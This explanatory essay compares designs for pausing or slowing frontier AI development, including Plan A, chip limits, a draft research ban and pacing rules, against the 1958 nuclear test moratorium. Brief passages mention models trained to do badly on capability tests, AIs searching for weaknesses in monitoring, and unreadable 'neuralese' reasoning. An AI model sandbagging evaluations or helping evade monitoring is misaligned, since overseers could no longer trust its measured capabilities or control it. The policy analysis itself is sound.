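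The AI Futures Project wrote in reply to readers that it prefers progress through compute to progress through algorithms, but only within a deal that lets each side destroy the other's chips. The condition matters because a government can destroy a data centre, but nobody can take back a method that people already know. More compute also lets developers build very large models that reason in readable text. To get the same capability from less compute, they might need *neuralese*, which is reasoning in a model's internal numbers that people can't read.

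Plan A would require companies to publish their AI research. This would make violations easier to spot, and companies would have less reason to pay for discoveries they must give to their competitors. Some readers doubted that publication would slow research much, since the first company to use a method still gains a head start and researchers like to publish. One of these readers reported that Romeo Dean, who co-wrote the plan, accepted that regulators would have to do most of the slowing.

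Kokotajlo acknowledges that these measures alone would make a collapse of the deal more dangerous. If the two countries started racing again, they might have 10 or 100 times as much compute as when they stopped. Plan A therefore requires each country to be able to destroy whatever the other has built since the deal, which would bring both back to roughly where they started. The United States would put almost all its data centres in Mongolia, where China could easily destroy them, and China would put its own in Canada. Each country's chips would also stop working without regular encrypted messages from the other. Plan A uses third countries so that an attack would kill nobody and would be less likely to start a war.

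Alexander gives three reasons for not pausing much longer. First, arms control agreements tend to collapse, and the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Second, a country that had hidden 1.5% of its chips might use them to build a dangerous AI in somewhat more than a decade. Third, better chips and algorithms will eventually make it possible to train a dangerous AI on a university's hardware, and no government could monitor everyone with that much computing power. These reasons apply to any long pause, even one that lets few chips accumulate.

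### If Plan A collapsed

Tom Davidson's criticism in Forethought concerns what happens if the deal fails and the data centres survive. Plan A is meant to prevent an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times the compute would make such an explosion about five times as fast. Davidson applies this to the plan's own forecast of compute growth:

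| Year of collapse | Compute relative to 2030 | Speed of the explosion | Time for what would have taken a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | About 100 times | About 25 times as fast | Two weeks |
| 2040 | About 10,000 times | About 600 times as fast | Less than a day |

A reader of Forethought replied that the time spent waiting for experiments can't be compressed like this. If a year of progress included ten week-long experiments, each depending on the last, it would still take at least ten weeks. This objection makes the figure for 2040 hard to believe, but it is a much weaker defense of the plan, because even ten weeks would leave governments little time to act.

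The banned algorithms would add to the jump. More countries and companies would also have enough compute and knowledge to start an intelligence explosion. Each would have to worry that another might secretly start one first, and this fear could itself end the deal.

How much this matters depends on what would happen without a deal. Davidson says that someone who thinks racing has a 99% chance of ending in extinction has little to lose from a faster explosion. But suppose the risk without a deal were 10%, and a shortage of compute would prevent any explosion. Plan A would then remove that shortage, and its collapse could cause the disaster it was meant to avoid.

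Davidson has three doubts about the deterrent. The first is whether either side could detect a violation quickly enough. A delay of days might let the violator finish, or copy its new models and methods to a safe place before losing its data centres. The violator could also use millions of expert-level AIs to look for weaknesses in the monitoring. He proposes that AIs everywhere refuse such work, although the people who maintain the monitoring would need some of the same help.

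He also doubts that a country could destroy the data centres in time, because the violator might send troops to defend them or secretly disable the shut-off mechanism in its chips. Keeping the violator's forces out of the host country would help. A third AI power would complicate matters. If Europe caught up and put some of its data centres within China's reach, the United States would depend on China to destroy them, and China and Europe might cooperate instead.

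Davidson worries most about whether a government would choose to carry out the threat. Under nuclear deterrence, fear of retaliation keeps each side from attacking. Here, the same fear would discourage the attack meant to punish a violation. If China destroyed America's data centres, it would expect to lose its own. To stop America from rebuilding quickly, China would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then could make up most of the physical economy.

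China might not improve its position by attacking the data centres. Both countries would keep some chips in storage, where the deterrent could not destroy them, in proportion to what each owned before the deal. In the scenario for 2040, China has about half as much compute as the United States while the data centres stand, but only a tenth as much once they are gone. A Chinese leader who thought the race had already begun would therefore have good reason to leave them standing. This makes the threat credible only while both governments remain convinced that a fast explosion would endanger everyone, and a change of government in either country could end that conviction.

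Davidson suggests that reliable AI systems could be programmed to destroy the data centres without human approval. This would make the threat more credible, but a false alarm could then wreck two economies. A reader of Forethought thought good enough monitoring would solve most of these problems. It would help with detection and reduce the doubts that might delay a response, but it would not make a government willing to destroy its own prosperity. Voters might also object before the data centres are built. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, quotes a critic who can't imagine Canadian voters letting China build thousands of data centres in their country. Mowshowitz thinks good enough terms would win them over.

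*Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* counts Davidson's criticism among the constructive ones. Davidson raised the problem in comments on a draft, and he still supports the basic idea of slowing down under a US–Chinese deal.

### Hold back chips and advance through software

Davidson's alternative is to ban the construction of data centres and chip factories, then let capability rise slowly through better algorithms. If this deal collapsed, there would be no large stock of unused compute to speed up the AI development that followed. The deal would also be easier to correct, because governments could allow more chips later. If they had allowed the chips first, they would have to destroy valuable property to change course.

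The main drawback is that developers would probably turn to neuralese sooner. Davidson thinks they will have to learn to make neuralese models safe eventually, but under Plan A they would have more capable readable models to help them. He leans towards starting with software but says he isn't sure which approach is safer.

Algorithms are also much easier to steal than data centres, and a secret project could use a stolen method to get more out of its few chips. Davidson suggests better security and a preference for methods that work only with a great deal of compute. Developers could also design their software and chips for each other, so that stolen software would run badly on other hardware. These measures would reduce the leakage, but developers would have to choose methods partly because they are of little use to others.

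Another objection is that nobody knows how to govern algorithms. Researchers can't predict which discovery will produce a large gain, and a government can't count ideas as it counts chips. One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement imagined an Indian company publishing a vague paper about training data, which leads some academics to suspect that its model has become more capable. By the time the American regulator raises the matter, several other companies have copied the technique. The reader doubted that this kind of regulation could slow algorithmic progress by more than a factor of two. The objection also applies to Plan A, which depends on regulators to restrain algorithms.

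Others in the same discussion wanted to limit chips even more tightly. One proposed keeping most of Plan A but severely restricting the supply of compute, and thought this might gain 15 to 30 years while algorithms improved slowly. Another reader's design does the most of any to make a sudden restart physically impossible. It would destroy many of the existing chips, the factories and the machines that equip them, and disperse the teams that know how to build them. The reader estimated that rebuilding the industry and training advanced models again would then take 10 to 20 years.

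The AI Futures Project replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but that hidden chips would matter more. A secret project with 100,000 chips would be small compared with the data centres of Plan A, but in a world that had dismantled its chip industry, it might have the most powerful computers anywhere and decades to improve its algorithms. The reader answered that chips wear out after about five years and that spies would probably find such a project. Both points depend on how well the governments had counted the chips before they began.

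### Stop training and research together

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, including Aaron Scher, drafted an international agreement in November 2025 that would restrict research as well as training. It would forbid training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, about a third of what DeepSeek-V3 needed, and require monitoring of runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Further training of an existing model would be limited to 10²³ operations. Anyone with AI chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s would have to keep them at a registered site. People could keep using existing models that the parties considered safe.

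The draft would ban research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify, for example by letting people train strong models on ordinary hardware. These restrictions matter because, as Barnett found, many useful methods need little compute, so a group could make progress with a cluster too small to register.

If the agreement held, few new methods would accumulate. Chips might still accumulate, because tracking them doesn't stop factories from making them, and customers of existing models might pay for more chips. If the agreement later collapsed, the speed of development would depend on how many chips there were and whether the research teams still existed.

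The burden would be heavy and would fall partly on people who had never trained a large model. Scientists would be barred from pursuing or publishing some of their ideas, and inspectors would have to examine their work. Patients and businesses would miss any benefits that better models might have brought. The AI Futures Project objected that even tighter limits on what researchers may tell each other would make it harder for the public to judge the risks of AI.

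The project calls a complete shutdown Plan S, and Lifland gives the draft as an example. Mowshowitz reports that the project's members have some sympathy for the idea but expect it to be unstable and hard to get countries to accept. They also think a pause that makes no use of capable AI would achieve less before it ended. Nate Soares, who leads the institute, considers Plan A unlikely to work as written. He hopes trying it would produce evidence alarming enough to make governments switch to Plan S.

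### Slow down without stopping

A government can also limit how companies improve their models while letting them continue. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* sets out four options for the United States. The simplest is a stopgap requiring companies to use all their compute to serve customers. This would stop frontier training at once, but companies could generate training data beforehand and use it once the stopgap ended.

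A more lasting version would reserve at least 70% of compute for customers and 25% for safety research. The remaining 5% could go to making models more capable. Because safety and capability research are hard to tell apart, auditors would mainly check that companies published the results and most of the code from the safety share. A company that used this share to improve its models would bear the whole expense while its competitors got the benefit. The project would begin with a safety share of about 5% and raise it once the rules worked. Companies would also have to agree not to train on their customers' data and not to buy data generated by other companies' AIs, since either would let them turn compute reserved for customers into research.

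The compute stored under this design is already running and could be switched to other work in days. The project assumes that some of the published safety work would also make models more capable, as much as another 5% of compute would. If the government repealed the rule and a company put half its compute into capability research, that research would have five to ten times as much compute as before. By the project's rule of thumb, it would then go three to five times as fast. That is a considerable jump, although far smaller than the one Davidson expects from a collapse of Plan A. The jump would also start from models that had kept improving in the meantime.

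The third option, a lag on the models used for AI research, keeps the store of latent capability small by design. The project suggests a lag of nine months. It would have the greatest effect when models were improving quickly, which is when a slowdown is most useful. Minimum compute shares, by contrast, add most of their extra time while models are still fairly weak. Under a lag, the public might get each model before the company's own researchers could use it. To enforce the lag, however, auditors would have to recognise when somebody was using a model for AI research, and companies would have an interest in making that hard to tell.

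The project's fourth option is a ceiling on risk. Several independent assessors would study each company from inside and estimate the chance that its work over the coming period would lead to an irreversible AI takeover. The company would have to keep that chance below, for example, 1% a month. This limit is far laxer than those in other industries, such as American aviation, where the rules allow a catastrophic failure about once in a billion flight hours. The project chose the figure because it doubted that the United States could do much better alone while staying ahead of China.

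A risk ceiling rewards companies for making models safer as well as for waiting. It also has no built-in end, since a company may advance whenever it can show that the next step is safe enough. But the risk estimates would depend on judgement. Companies would press assessors for low estimates, and a government could use high ones to punish a company it disliked. When the project set out the options, it described a risk ceiling as probably the ideal regime if governments could run it well. By December it was arguing that risk assessments were the wrong way to slow AI for now, and that caps on research compute were more promising.

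Amodei's proposals are of this kind. In September he wrote that pacing does not mean halting training, and that companies should take long enough over each model to make it safe and let outsiders confirm this (Amodei). On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposed a law that would require companies to assess risks, submit to outside tests and admit resident evaluators. The law would also limit the pace of the frontier and set a speed limit on AI that improves AI. Under the speed limit, companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve later ones, and a government agency could lengthen the wait. Anthropic would try a 14-day wait on its own.

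Lifland welcomed the waiting period and gave the AI Futures Project's estimates of its effect. The estimates assume that the rule begins in January 2027 and applies to every improvement in a model, which he calls generous.

| Waiting period | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
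| 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians of very wide ranges. When the rule ended, companies could immediately use models two or three months newer, so the rule would build up little latent capability, but it would also gain little time. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, and would therefore need an international deal. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate one. If China refused and was determined to race, he would resume research at the slowest pace that kept the United States from falling behind.

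Much of this disagreement is about how hard the safety problem is. If Amodei is right that good choices can make the risks very small, pausing for a few months at the right moments may be enough, and a design that builds up almost no latent capability is attractive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. If the problem takes a decade to solve, any design that allows that much time has to deal with whatever capability accumulates in the meantime.

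### End in steps

The rules for ending a pause can spread the release of any stored capability over time. Belrose objected that this only partly helps, because the hardware that developers may legally use would still have to grow faster than it would without a pause. How much faster depends on how long the phase-out lasts.

Suppose the world's AI compute grows by a factor of 3.3 a year, as it has been doing, and a two-year pause holds the largest training run at a fixed size. By the end, the chips would allow a run 11 times as large. If they keep accumulating during a phase-out of *n* years, the permitted size must grow each year by a factor of

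3.3 × 11^(1/*n*)

for training runs to return to their old path.

| Length of phase-out | Yearly growth in the largest permitted run |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 36 times |
| 2 years | 11 times |
| 5 years | 5.3 times |
| 10 years | 4.2 times |

A one-year phase-out would hardly differ from a sudden end. With a ten-year phase-out, training runs would grow only about a quarter faster than they did before the pause. Governments could also stop chips from accumulating once the phase-out began. Training runs could then grow at the pre-pause rate of 3.3 times a year and would use up the stockpiled chips in two years.

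Governments could also leave the gap open permanently. If they let runs grow at the old rate while the chip supply also grew at its old rate, every run would happen two years later than it would have without the pause, and the extra chips would serve customers or safety research. This resembles the replay in Gan's model. There would be no jump as long as the rule held, but the extra chips would remain available to anyone who broke it.

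Small steps are safer than large ones at the same average speed. Growth of 3.3 times a year is about 35% a quarter, and a regulator could allow one such step at a time and test each new model before permitting the next. Equal steps in compute might still produce unequal steps in capability, because some methods become useful only at larger scale. A limit on capability, such as the ceiling in Plan A, would address this directly if governments could measure capability reliably. The AI Futures Project recommends combining many tests and keeping some secret. Companies might train a model to do badly on these tests, but the project thinks auditors could probably detect this by training the model further on the tested skills.

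Someone would also have to decide when each step was safe. The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A explains in detail how both governments would see what computers are doing but includes no procedure for making decisions. This omission matters most at the end of the pause. If either government could veto a higher ceiling, the one that wanted to go faster would have a growing reason to leave. If the ceiling rose automatically unless both objected, the more cautious government couldn't stop it on its own.

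A fixed date avoids such disputes but gives everyone a known moment to start, as the end of the naval holiday did for Britain's shipyards. It is harder to prepare for the end of a pause that depends on a condition, such as independent assessors agreeing that developers could control the next level of AI. Nobody would know when a stockpile would become useful, so building one would be less attractive. But experts might argue for years about whether the condition had been met and never all agree, and impatience could end the pause more abruptly than a fixed date would have.

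Requiring notice before withdrawal reduces surprise. The 1963 test ban treaty requires three months' notice, whereas in August 1961 the Soviet Union announced its return to testing 32 hours before the first explosion. For AI, three months might be too short for a rival to restart, especially since stored compute reduces the time it has to respond. A longer notice period would give both sides time to prepare, which makes the restart more equal but not necessarily slower. Japan gave two years' notice that it would leave the naval treaties, and several navies had already designed new battleships when the limits lapsed.

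A notice period would do more if the latent capability shrank during it. The remote shut-off in Plan A could serve this purpose. A country that gave notice might have to let its rival switch off the chips it had added since the deal before either side could resume training. But a government ready to leave an agreement has little reason to comply, so both sides would need the means to enforce this requirement.

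### The designs and the weaknesses of the 1958 halt

The next table compares the designs. Its third column assumes that the restrictions end suddenly, and most of its entries are rough judgements.

| Design | What accumulates | Speed after a sudden end | Monitoring needed | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | Chips, up to 10,000-fold by 2040; banned algorithms | Near the pre-deal pace if the deterrent works; 25 times as fast or more if it fails | Chip factories, data centres and research in both countries | Dependence on a rival; most of the economy if the deterrent is used |
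| Chip limits with slow progress in software | Few chips; methods that others can steal | Near the old pace | Chip factories, secret projects and new algorithms | Less growth; models that are harder to understand |
| Dismantled chip industry | Mainly ideas | Very slow for 10 to 20 years | Hidden chips and new factories | Huge financial losses; scarce computing |
| Limits on training and research | Chips, if customers pay for them | Fast if chips are plentiful and teams survive | Small clusters and researchers' work | Lost benefits; less freedom of research |
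| Minimum shares for customers and safety | Compute that companies can reassign | About three to five times as fast | Auditors inside companies | Slower progress; published research |
| Lag on models used for research | Improvements made during the lag | A brief catch-up | Auditors who can recognise AI research | Slower progress, mostly at high capability |
| Risk ceiling | Whatever the assessors have not yet allowed | Depends on what they have held back | Deep access and sound estimates of risk | Disputes and political misuse |

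The 1958 moratorium covered only explosions and allowed preparation to continue. Plan A deliberately allows chips to accumulate in the same way and relies on the deterrent to make the accumulation harmless. The draft agreement comes closest to covering preparation as well, but it requires inspecting research. A ban on new chip factories is the easiest limit on preparation to check, because a factory takes years to build and is hard to hide.

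Nobody in 1958 had defined a nuclear test, which left room for the hydronuclear experiments at Los Alamos. A limit of 10²⁴ operations is much clearer, but "AI research", "safety research" and "1% risk" are still vague, and companies would look for similar gaps. The AI Futures Project's publication rule is a sensible response because auditors could check what a company has released instead of having to judge the purpose of its research.

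France was never part of the moratorium, and its tests gave the Soviet Union an argument for resuming. Rules that bind only American companies would make this problem worse because they would leave out the main rival, China. Based on the project's estimate of how long China would take to catch up, such rules could last only about a year unless China adopted similar ones. Latent capability would therefore have less time to build up, and the project considers a deterrent much less important for a domestic slowdown than for an international one.

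In 1961 one side was ready to resume testing and the other was not. Plan A would narrow such gaps by sharing algorithms and letting China build much more compute. This would remove one temptation to break out, but Davidson warns that if the deal collapsed and the data centres were not destroyed, China would be far more likely to win the race than it is today. He fears that a Chinese victory could put the whole world under one dictator. American negotiators would therefore have to weigh the benefit of a smaller gap during the pause against the risk of a weaker position afterwards.

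The ten weeks of warning before the 1958 halt set off a rush of tests. None of the AI designs fully avoids such a rush, since all would require public debate or negotiation before they began. Companies could use that time to finish large training runs, generate data and order chips. A government could reduce the rush by basing each company's allowance on the compute and capability it had when talks opened, so that later additions would not increase the allowance.
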